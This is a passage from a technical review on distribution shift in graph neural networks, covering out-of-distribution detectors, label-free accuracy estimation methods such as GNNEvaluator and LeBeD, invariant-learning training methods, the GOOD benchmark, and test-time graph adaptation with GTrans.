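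More complex detectors did not reliably help. Among six methods, plain entropy ranked best on the popularity split. Disagreement among several copies of the model, a method similar to the check that flagged the 2021 alloys, ranked best on the other two splits.

### When a more accurate model is a worse detector

The same study tested whether changing the GNN's design would improve accuracy on shifted nodes. The new version used GraphSAGE instead of a GCN, replaced one of three rounds of message passing with a step that processes each node's own features, and added skip connections. The table tallies its results against the original's on seven graphs.

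| Split | Accuracy on shifted nodes: better / same / worse | Detection of shifted nodes: better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 5 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| Locality | 3 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 6 |
| Density | 5 / 2 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 3 |

The new design was more accurate in 13 of the 21 comparisons and worse at detecting shifted nodes in 16. Bazhenov and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off. A model predicts well on shifted nodes when it represents them much like familiar ones, but that similarity makes them harder to detect.

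The evidence comes from a single design change, and the density split does not fit the pattern. Some of the loss in detection may also be harmless. If a model becomes better at classifying unpopular nodes, it should become more certain about them, and a detector based on uncertainty should then flag fewer of them. The trade-off is a problem only where the improved model still misclassifies many of the nodes the detector no longer flags. Counting wins and losses across all shifted nodes does not show whether this happens. A developer comparing two models would do better to check how many of each model's wrong predictions the detector flags.

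### Detectors for materials models

GNNSafe and entropy both need class outputs, which a model that predicts a quantity does not have. For such models, a detector can compare a new input's representation inside the GNN with those of the training data. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 such detectors on four GNNs, including ALIGNN, across five crystal properties. To create shifts, they divided the crystals in 15 ways, for example into oxides and non-oxides, or cubic and non-cubic crystals, and trained on the larger group. After they dropped groups that were too small, 264 combinations of GNN, property and division remained.

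The detectors performed close to chance, with average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.53. The best one measured the angle between a crystal's representation and that of its nearest training crystal.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to separate familiar from unfamiliar crystals using the same representations. The probe needs examples labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, so it cannot serve as a detector in practice, but it shows whether the representations contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

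| Property | Probe | Best detector | Average detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Stiffness against shearing | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Stiffness against compression | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Highest vibration frequency | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

For the first two properties, the representations contain some information that the detectors mostly miss, and in some combinations the probe reached an AUC close to 1, but the gap between the probe and the best single detector is small. For the other three properties, even the probe found no such information. Yu and colleagues suggest that these GNNs keep only the coarse quantities they need, such as density and average bond stiffness, and discard details of composition and symmetry.

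It is still surprising that a linear classifier cannot tell oxides, for example, from other crystals using a GNN's representation, since the GNN's input includes every atom's element. Yu and colleagues confirmed that crystals in the two groups often differed substantially in features calculated from their formulas. This suggests running detectors on the input itself. They did not test that, but features of this kind did separate most of the badly predicted 2021 alloys from the training data.

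The low scores also reflect the choice of shifts. The GNNs made larger errors on the unfamiliar crystals in only 153 of the 264 combinations. In the other 111, a perfect detector would have raised alarms about predictions that were no worse than usual. Among the 153, detection was better where the errors increased more. For the best detector, doubling the ratio of error on unfamiliar crystals to error on familiar ones went with an AUC about 0.18 higher, though the size of the error explained less than half of the variation in AUC.

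A lab could use such a detector to decide which predictions to discard. Discarding predictions for the crystals that looked most unfamiliar removed more large errors than discarding at random, but it achieved only 14% to 37% of what was possible with perfect knowledge of the errors. The study did not include newer GNNs such as MACE, or methods that use disagreement among models.

### Estimating accuracy from simulated shifts

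Scores for individual nodes don't give an overall error rate, but a simple way to estimate one is to use the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on held-out labelled nodes, and 80% of those nodes have a confidence above 0.7. If only 60% of nodes in the deployment graph have a confidence above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 60%. This method relies on confidence keeping the same relation to accuracy, and Bahi's analysis of calibration showed that a change in homophily breaks that relation.

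Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GNNEvaluator*, train a second model to predict the first one's accuracy. The method has six steps:

1. Take a part of the labelled training graph that resembles the whole.
2. Make 400 altered copies of it, by deleting links, keeping only some of the nodes, blanking out features or mixing nodes together.
3. Run the released GNN on each copy. The labels are known, so this gives its true accuracy on each one. For a GCN trained on one citation network, the accuracies ranged from 40% to 80%.
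4. Compare the GNN's representation of each node in a copy with its representation of each node in the training graph, using cosine similarity. This is 1 for two representations that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, it is 24 / 25 = 0.96.
5. Train a new GNN, the evaluator, to predict the accuracy on each copy from these similarities and the copy's links.
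6. Calculate the same similarities for the unlabelled deployment graph and let the evaluator predict the accuracy there.

The researchers tested the method on three citation networks, from ACM, DBLP and the Microsoft Academic Graph, where the task is to classify papers into six fields of computer science. They trained four kinds of GNN, and a neural network that uses only the papers' features, on one citation network and applied them to another. Accuracies are in percent and errors in percentage points. The last column gives the lowest average error among the competing methods, which the researchers adapted from image recognition.

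| Trained on, then used on | GCN accuracy, old network | GCN accuracy, new network | Error of estimate, GCN | Error of estimate, all five models | Best competitor, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, Microsoft | 83 | 51 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| ACM, DBLP | 83 | 68 | 11.8 | 12.9 | 18.2 |
| Microsoft, ACM | 89 | 43 | 5.5 | 16.4 | 22.0 |
| Microsoft, DBLP | 89 | 60 | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.9 |
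| DBLP, ACM | 98 | 70 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 13.1 |
| DBLP, Microsoft | 98 | 56 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 17.2 |

GNNEvaluator had a lower average error than every competitor in all six cases. Its estimates were off by about 11 points on average across those cases. They are accurate enough to reveal a drop from 98% to 56%, but not a drop of 5 points.

Even for the collapses, the estimates are less impressive than they seem. For the GCN, the average error over the six cases is 8.0 points, the same as if someone had guessed 58% every time. Nobody could have known beforehand to guess 58%, but the comparison suggests that the method is better at detecting that a graph is unlike the training data than at telling one such graph from another. Some estimates were much worse. For one kind of GNN trained on the Microsoft network and used on ACM, the true accuracy was about 39% and the estimate was off by 30 points.

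The quality of the estimates also depends on the simulated copies. Deleting links and blanking out features can imitate missing data, but probably not a community with different citation habits.

### When the training graph is unavailable

GNNEvaluator needs the training graph for its comparisons. A bank that uses a model trained by another company may not have it, because the training data contain other people's transactions. Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Online GNN Evaluation Under Test-time Graph Distribution Shifts*, propose a score called LeBeD for this situation. It works in three steps:

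1. Run the released GNN on the new graph and record the class it predicts for each node.
2. Take an untrained GNN of the same design, with the same starting weights that the released one had, and train it on the new graph to reproduce those predictions. Stop when its representations are about as good at predicting which nodes are linked as the released model's are.
3. Measure the distance between the weights of the two models. If the released model has weights of 0.5 and 1.2, and the new one has 0.8 and 0.8, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

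If the new graph resembles the old one, training on the released model's predictions should be much like the original training and end at similar weights, so a large distance between the two sets of weights suggests a large error. This relationship depends on when training stops. On one of the citation networks, training a GraphSAGE model for a fixed 200 steps changed the rank correlation between distance and error from 0.61 to −0.55.

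LeBeD's distance can be used to rank graphs but does not convert to an error rate, so Zheng and colleagues tested how well it ranks many graphs by true error. The table gives rank correlations averaged over four GNNs and a feature-only network. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Shift | Graph | LeBeD | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed features | Cora | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Changed features | Amazon products | 0.78 | −0.15 |
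| Different source | ACM | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Different source | DBLP | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Different source | Microsoft | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Later papers | ogb-arxiv | 0.56 | 0.28 |

LeBeD was the most reliable of the methods tested at estimating error without correct answers. Average confidence had a correlation of −0.55 with error for a GCN on the Amazon products data and 0.94 for another GNN on the same data, so a user could not tell whether higher confidence meant more or less error. But LeBeD was weaker on realistic shifts than on artificial changes to features. On the later papers, its average correlation of 0.56 includes 0.87 for the feature-only network, and the four GNNs averaged only 0.49.

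A company that serves the same model to fifty banks could use such a ranking to decide which bank's predictions to check first, but a single bank with one graph would learn little from it. The method also needs the model's starting weights, which suppliers don't usually keep or share.

### Graphs that change over time

*Test-time GNN Model Evaluation on Dynamic Graphs* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts GNNEvaluator to graphs whose links carry dates. Its method, DyGEval, creates simulated graphs by deleting varying shares of the links from part of the training period. It runs the released model on each simulated graph, compares the representations with those from training, and trains an evaluator to predict the model's score. The evaluator is a transformer that receives no links, because the researchers found it hard to compare the links of two graphs that change continuously.

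The task is to predict which partners a node will interact with most in the coming period, such as the countries a nation will trade with or the genres a listener will play. NDCG scores the model's ranking against the ideal one, giving less credit for items further down the list. Suppose a listener will spend 70% of the time on rock and 30% on jazz. Each genre gets a credit of 2 to the power of its share, minus 1, which is 0.62 for rock and 0.23 for jazz, and the credit for the second-place genre is divided by 1.58. Ranking rock first gives a total of 0.77 and ranking jazz first gives 0.63, so the wrong order has an NDCG of 0.63 / 0.77 = 0.81.

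Li and colleagues tested three models on three datasets. For each dataset, they made eight test graphs that began at different times after the training period. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Dataset | True NDCG | Average error, DyGEval | Average error, GNNEvaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between nations | 0.113 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Music genres | 0.129 | 0.056 | 0.073 |
| Reddit communities | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.079 |

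An error of 0.07 is large here, even on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, because the true scores are so low. The errors are roughly 40% to 60% of the scores being estimated. DyGEval ranked the three models correctly on the genre and Reddit data. On the trade data it ranked the best model last, but the true scores there, between 0.112 and 0.115, are too close for the order to matter.

### Why concept shift can leave every score unchanged

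GNNEvaluator, LeBeD and DyGEval all explicitly assume covariate shift. The need for an assumption like this limits what any method can do without labels.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 accounts, and 100 of them pay a certain kind of exchange. The model labels those 100 honest and is right about 96 of them. It is also right about 864 of the other 900, so its overall accuracy is 96%. Then a regulator bans payments to that kind of exchange, and all 100 accounts count as illicit. The model still labels them honest, so it is wrong about all 100 and its accuracy falls to 86.4%.

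On the day of the ban, no feature and no link has changed. The GNN therefore produces the same representations and the same outputs as the day before, and every method gives the same result:

- The energy of each account is the same, before and after spreading.
- GNNEvaluator and DyGEval receive the same similarities and predict the same accuracy.
- LeBeD trains its new model on the old model's predictions, which have not changed, so it arrives at the same distance.

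The reason is visible in the formula for accuracy. If f(G) is the class that the model predicts for input G, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_G P(G)\, P\big(Y = f(G) \mid G\big)$$

Every score in this section depends only on the inputs and the model, so it can respond to a change in P(G) or in f. Concept shift changes P(Y | G) instead. If the correct answers change but the inputs do not, no method can detect the change without labels collected after it.

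Pure concept shift is rare. Customers would soon react to the ban, and the change in their payments might raise an alarm. But the alarm would show only that payments had changed, and accounts that behaved as before would still look familiar. Something similar seems to have happened with the Bitcoin ledger, where the features as a whole barely changed while unflagged payments became much more likely to be illicit.

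Some concept shifts can be detected from the inputs. For example, a company can notice a fall in homophily by comparing nodes with their neighbours. Estimating the model's accuracy from such a change is harder. Bahi, whose calibration method needs an accuracy estimate, calls this the central unsolved problem for calibrating GNNs under shift.

### How many fresh labels are needed

Fresh labels settle the question directly, and estimating overall accuracy takes fewer than one might expect. If a company checks n randomly chosen nodes and a share p of the predictions is right, the standard error of that share is

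$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the bank's case, a random sample of 400 accounts would put the accuracy after the ban at about 86%, give or take 3.4 points, well below the earlier 96%.

Labeling even a few random nodes gives an accuracy estimate that compares well with those from the methods above. When the true accuracy is 50%, an estimate from 14 nodes is off by 10.5 points on average, about the same as GNNEvaluator's estimates on the citation networks. With 100 nodes, the average error is 4 points. Estimating accuracy without labels is therefore useful mainly when a company has many graphs to monitor, or when even a few labels are very slow or expensive to get.

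The labels have to be recent, however, and a rare class needs far more of them, as in the earlier example of abusive accounts.

A detector can help staff decide which nodes to check. Suppose it flags 10% of the nodes as unfamiliar, and staff check 100 flagged nodes and 100 others. If the model is right about 60 of the flagged nodes and 90 of the others, its overall accuracy is about 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%. Each group is weighted by its share of all nodes, because pooling the 200 answers without weights would give 75%. The sample has to include unflagged nodes, since a bank that checked only unfamiliar accounts would never have looked at the 100 that the ban made illicit.

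## Training methods built for shifted graphs, compared with ordinary training

Researchers have developed methods intended to train GNNs that fail less often on new graphs, or to adjust a trained GNN to a new graph without labels. Most of these methods beat ordinary training in the papers that introduced them, but comparisons by other teams have found much smaller gains.

### Keeping the relations that stay the same

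Many of the methods use invariant learning, which treats data as coming from several environments, such as different years, countries or laboratories. It aims to make the model rely only on information that has the same relation to the answer in all of them.

Wu and colleagues, in the paper that divides a graph into ego-graphs, use a citation network as an example. A paper's venue indicates its field in any year, while its citation count depends on both the field and the year. In a simplified version of their model, y is a score for the paper's field, v is what the venue suggests and c is what the citations suggest:

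$$y = v + n_1, \qquad c = y + n_2 + s$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent random noise with variance 1, and s is a shift that is the same for every paper in an environment. If the model predicts (1 − t)v + tc, its mean squared error in an environment is

$$R(s) = (1-t)^2 + t^2 + t^2 s^2$$

Suppose the training data come equally from environments with s = 0 and s = 2. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which gives citations a weight of t = 0.25 and leads to errors of 0.625 and 0.875 respectively. A model that ignores citations (t = 0) has an error of 1 in both. In a new environment with s = 5, the ordinary model's error rises to 2.19, while the model without citations stays at 1.

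Invariant learning can therefore perform worse than ordinary training, because it ignores the information that citations contain about the field. In this example, it is better only when the new environment differs by a shift of more than about 2.4.

### Artificial environments for nodes

Wu and colleagues' method, EERM, penalises differences in error between environments. Its loss is

$$\text{Var}_e(R_e) + \beta \, \text{Mean}_e(R_e)$$

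where $R_e$ is the error in environment e and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. In the example, the variance is 4t⁴, which is zero only if the model ignores citations. The mean is 1 − 2t + 4t². With β = 1 the best t is about 0.23, hardly different from ordinary training, and with β = 0.001 it is about 0.05.

A company usually has one training graph and so only one environment. EERM makes more by repeating four steps:

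1. Several editing programs each add and delete links in the training graph, up to a limit. The labels stay the same.
2. The GNN makes predictions on each edited graph, which gives one error per graph.
3. The editors adjust their changes to make those errors differ as much as possible.
4. The GNN adjusts its weights to reduce the loss above.

The theory assumes that every ego-graph contains some information that predicts the label equally well in all environments, with only random noise left over. It also assumes that the label's relation to everything else in the ego-graph can change arbitrarily. Wu and colleagues' guarantee applies to a loss computed over real environments. Using edited graphs instead requires that the edits resemble real changes and leave the correct labels the same. An edit that links an honest account to a fraud ring might make the account's label wrong, and editing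 links cannot imitate a change in features.

In published experiments, EERM raised one GNN's accuracy from 41.5% to 44.9% on computer-science papers from 2018–2020. On the Elliptic data, it improved F1 by about 10% on average, but the scores still fell when the dark market closed.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reran EERM with four kinds of GNN in *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation*. EERM beat ordinary training in 11 of 20 comparisons and ran out of memory on the largest dataset. Wu and colleagues had reported consistent gains on Cora, to which they had added misleading features, but in the rerun EERM did worse than ordinary training on Cora with all four GNNs. For a graph attention network, accuracy was 85.0% with EERM and 94.8% with ordinary training. Jin and colleagues used the standard GCN, which averages over neighbours, while the original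 code did not. This difference may explain the GCN's result but not the other three.

### Selecting the part of a graph that matters

For tasks that give one answer per graph, invariant learning can train a model to find the part of the graph that determines the answer, such as the group of atoms that makes a molecule toxic. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called CIGA, in which one GNN selects a subgraph and another predicts the label from that subgraph alone.

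Suppose the task is to tell whether a graph contains a "house" shape or a ring, and in training most houses are attached to a hexagon. A selector trained only for accuracy might pick the hexagon. CIGA also compares the selected subgraph with those from other training graphs and maximises

$$\log \frac{e^{\phi_{\text{same}}}}{e^{\phi_{\text{same}}} + \sum e^{\phi_{\text{other}}}}$$

where φ is the similarity between two subgraphs, "same" is a graph with the same label and "other" runs over graphs with different labels. If 90% of house graphs have a hexagon, two of them chosen at random both have one 81% of the time, but both always have a house. Selecting the house therefore gives a higher value on average.

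This comparison alone would let the selection grow to include the whole graph. CIGA's stronger version therefore also trains the model so that the unselected part predicts the label as well as possible, but no better than the selected part.

CIGA assumes that, within a class, the part of a graph that determines the label varies less than the misleading part. This assumption can fail in chemistry. If molecules are toxic for several unrelated reasons but most of the toxic ones in the training data share a scaffold, the scaffold varies less than the parts that cause toxicity.

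The table compares CIGA with ordinary training on synthetic graphs and on the DrugOOD data. "Bias" is how strongly each class is associated with one background shape in training. The fourth column shows the score of ordinary training after random shuffling has removed the shift. Scores are accuracy for the synthetic graphs and AUC for DrugOOD.

| Test | Ordinary training | CIGA | No shift | Share of the loss recovered |
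|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes, bias 0.60 | 55.5 | 69.3 | 88.7 | 42% |
| Synthetic shapes, bias 0.90 | 49.6 | 63.4 | 88.7 | 35% |
| Drugs, new assays | 71.8 | 73.2 | 85.6 | 10% |
| Drugs, new scaffolds | 68.9 | 69.7 | 84.7 | 5% |
| Drugs, new sizes | 66.7 | 67.8 | 85.8 | 6% |

CIGA was the best method on all three drug tests, where several of its rivals did worse than ordinary training. But it recovered much less of the lost performance on these real molecules than on synthetic graphs. The synthetic graphs fit its assumptions exactly, because one shape decides each label. Nobody knows whether a subgraph plays the same role in most drug tests, and a change of laboratory can alter the measured result for the same molecule.

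### The GOOD benchmark

Gui and colleagues compared ten training methods on GOOD, a benchmark of 11 datasets. For each dataset, they chose one or two properties that should not affect the answer, such as a molecule's size, a paper's year or a gamer's language. They made a covariate split and a concept split from each property, for a total of 34 splits.

For a covariate split, Gui and colleagues sort the data by a property and put different ranges in the training and test sets. In a concept split, both sets contain every range, but the property is linked to the label differently in each. For example, 90% of the large molecules might be active in the training set and only 10% in the test set. Gui and colleagues cannot alter real molecules, so they create the link by choosing which ones to include. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*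 criticises this selection because it limits the splits that researchers can make.

These are some of the results for ordinary training, out of 100. The shifted scores come from models chosen with shifted validation data.

| Task and shift | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, molecule size, covariate | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| HIV, molecule size, concept | 88.1 | 63.3 |
| Handwritten digits with added colours, covariate | 78.0 | 28.6 |
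| Synthetic shapes, graph size, covariate | 92.3 | 51.7 |
| Papers by year, covariate | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| Papers by year, concept | 74.8 | 67.3 |

Scores fell by an average of 18 points across the 30 classification splits. The drops were largest on data the researchers had constructed, and the drop on real papers split by time was among the smallest.

Ordinary training had the best score on only 1 of the 34 shifted splits. But it was compared with seven or eight other methods on each, so it would have come first on about four if all the methods were equally good.

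GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the environment where the model does worst, came first on eight splits, more than any other method. It beat ordinary training on 22 of the 34 splits, but its average gain over the 30 classification splits was 0.13 points, compared with the 18 points lost to the shift. EERM ran on ten of the node splits and did better than ordinary training on three, worse on six and the same on one. SR-GNN, the correction for biased labels described earlier, did worse than ordinary training on all seven covariate splits for nodes.

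A method could also help with one kind of shift and hurt with another. DIR, which selects subgraphs as CIGA does, raised the HIV score from 63.3 to 72.6 on the concept split by size but lowered it from 59.9 to 57.1 on the covariate split. A developer would need to know which kind of shift to expect before choosing DIR.

### The data used to choose the model

During training, developers save many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on held-out validation data. Gui and colleagues compared choosing the version with familiar validation data and with shifted validation data. On the HIV concept split by size, ordinary training scored 44.8, worse than guessing, when they used familiar data, and 63.3 when they used shifted data. No special method in the benchmark improved on ordinary training by that much on any split.

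Validating on shifted data gave a better result on 31 of the 34 splits. On the classification splits, the average gain was 2.1 points, about 16 times the average gain from switching to GroupDRO. However, this requires labelled examples from a shifted environment, and a company that has some could also add them to its training data.

Special methods usually have more settings to choose, so they depend more on good validation data. *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) introduces the E2A method and varies its settings on GOOD's synthetic shapes, split by size. The number of steps and the step size mattered a great deal, but accuracy on familiar data hardly fell even at large values, so familiar validation data would give a developer little help in choosing them.

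### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

GOOD's scores date from 2022, and its baseline has since improved. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) reran the benchmark's task of predicting a molecule's solubility, using the same network design and settings for every method. On new scaffolds, ordinary training had an error of 0.166, compared with 0.200 in 2022, when the best special method reached 0.193. Changing the set-up of ordinary training thus reduced the error more than any special method had in 2022. Error still rose under shift, from 0.122 on familiar data to 0.233 on new sizes.

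Some researchers now question what earlier methods treated as invariant. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Graph Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that the same pattern of links can mean different things at different times. In their example, physicists and biologists cited most mathematics papers in the 1990s, while AI researchers may do so in the 2020s. Their method learns which paths through the graph to follow, based on how similar linked nodes are. They report an average improvement of 3.87% over nine earlier methods on seven datasets. The method still needs some relation that stays the same, and it keeps EERM's penalty on differences in error between environments.

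Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested twelve models on 25 datasets. Two use only links, three are GNNs with ordinary training (GCN, GraphSAGE and a graph attention network), and seven are pretrained models, five of them graph foundation models. The pretrained models first learn from the same nine datasets, seven of which are also among the 25 test datasets. None of the twelve models uses invariant learning, so the study tests whether pretraining helps under shift. It covers four kinds:

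- **Degree.** The models train on the 60% of nodes with the most links and face the 20% with the fewest. The pretrained model GraphMAE lost the least on average over six graphs, 6.75 points.
- **Time.** The models train on papers up to 2010 and face papers from 2017 onwards. The smallest loss was 9.61 points, by the foundation model OFA.
- **Scaffold.** The models face molecules with new cores.
- **New entities in a knowledge graph.** This is a network of facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", in which the models have to fill in a missing entity. The measure is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so ranking it fourth scores 0.25. The pretrained model BGRL was best on one knowledge graph with 0.231 but scored 0.088 on the other, while OFA was best there with 0.186 and scored 0.075 on the first.

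The scaffold results show why the size of the loss is a poor way to choose a model. These are AUC scores for predicting whether a molecule blocks an enzyme called BACE and whether it is toxic:

| Model | BACE, random split | BACE, new scaffolds | Toxicity, random split | Toxicity, new scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, ordinary training | 66.7 | 56.9 | 80.9 | 74.9 |
| UniGraph2 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 75.5 | 70.2 |
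| BGRL | 85.3 | 61.7 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| OFA | 84.0 | 66.6 | 81.8 | 75.5 |

A model's score can drop little under shift because it was low to begin with. GraphSAGE had the smallest drop on BACE but scored about 10 points below OFA on the new scaffolds. UniGraph2 had the smallest drop on toxicity but the lowest score of the ten models tested there.

Pretraining clearly helped on BACE, but the pretraining data include large collections of molecules, so the "new" scaffolds may have been less new to those models. It helped much less on ordinary graphs with a shift in degree. On PubMed, a citation network, GraphSAGE with ordinary training scored 88.2 on the nodes with few links, and the best pretrained model scored 88.8. On a network of Wikipedia articles, the scores were 76.2 and 76.5. These gains were small even though both networks were among the pretraining datasets.

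### Adapting to an unlabelled graph

The methods described so far prepare a model before anyone knows what the new graph looks like. Once the new graph is available, developers can use it to adapt the model, even without labels. StruRW and Pairwise Alignment retrain the model using both the training graph and the new one. Zhang and colleagues use the term test-time adaptation for cases where developers have only the trained model and the new graph, as a bank would with a model from a supplier.

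Jin and colleagues' method, GTrans, leaves the model's weights alone and edits the new graph. It works as follows:

1. Run the GNN on the graph and record each node's representation, z.
2. Delete some links at random and run the GNN again, which gives each node another representation, ẑ.
3. Shuffle the features among the nodes and run it once more, which gives z̃.
4. Compute a loss that is low when z is similar to ẑ and unlike z̃:

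$$L_s = \sum_i \big(1 - \cos(\hat z_i, z_i)\big) - \sum_i \big(1 - \cos(\tilde z_i, z_i)\big)$$

5. Change the features and delete some links to reduce this loss, repeat for 5 or 10 rounds, and make predictions on the edited graph.

For a node with similarities of 0.8 to ẑ and 0.3 to z̃, the loss is (1 − 0.8) − (1 − 0.3) = −0.5. If an edit changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to (1 − 0.9) − (1 − 0.1) = −0.8. After the edit, the node's representation depends less on any single link and more on its own features and surroundings.

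This loss contains no labels, so reducing it need not reduce the true error. Jin and colleagues prove when it does. An edit of step size ε changes the true error $L_c$ by approximately

$$-\epsilon \, \nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_s$$

where each ∇ lists how fast that loss rises with each feature and link. If the true error rises at rates (2, 1) for two features and the label-free loss at rates (1, 1), the product is 3, and a step of 0.01 lowers the true error by about 0.03. If the label-free loss rises at rates (1, −3), the product is −1 and the same step raises the true error by 0.01. The steps also have to be small. Nobody can compute the product in deployment, because it requires the labels.

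The table shows the results for a GCN. The Elliptic score is F1 after training on only five time steps, the Twitch score is AUC and the others are accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | EERM | GTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, added misleading features | 91.6 | 87.2 | 94.7 |
| Elliptic, later payments | 50.9 | 54.0 | 55.9 |
| Computer-science papers, later years | 38.6 | out of memory | 41.6 |
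| Facebook, other universities | 54.0 | 54.2 | 54.3 |
| Twitch, other languages | 59.9 | 59.9 | 60.4 |

Across four GNNs and six datasets, GTrans improved on ordinary training in 20 of 24 cases, though often by less than half a point. It did worse in the other four, by at most 0.6 points, and three of those were on the Facebook dataset.

GTrans helped far more when Jin and colleagues damaged the data. After they replaced the features of 30% of Cora's test nodes with random numbers, it raised a GCN's accuracy from 44% to 67%. After an attacker altered a quarter of the links among the computer-science papers, it raised accuracy from 20% to 63%. In these tests GTrans also used the training labels. An edit can undo random noise and an attacker's changes because they are errors, but new payments by a new kind of criminal are correct data.

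Adaptation could harm fraud detection because GTrans tends to make the nodes of each class more alike, which may make an unusual account look like the ordinary customers it deals with. GTrans also cannot correct for the regulator's ban in the earlier example, since the ban changes neither the features nor the links.

A bank can check whether GTrans's edits help with fairly few labels, because only accounts whose predictions change can affect the comparison. If GTrans changes 500 predictions out of 10,000, investigators can check a random 100 of those 500. If the new prediction is right for 70 and the old one for 30, the edits fix about 350 predictions and make about 150 wrong, which raises accuracy by about 2 percentage points.
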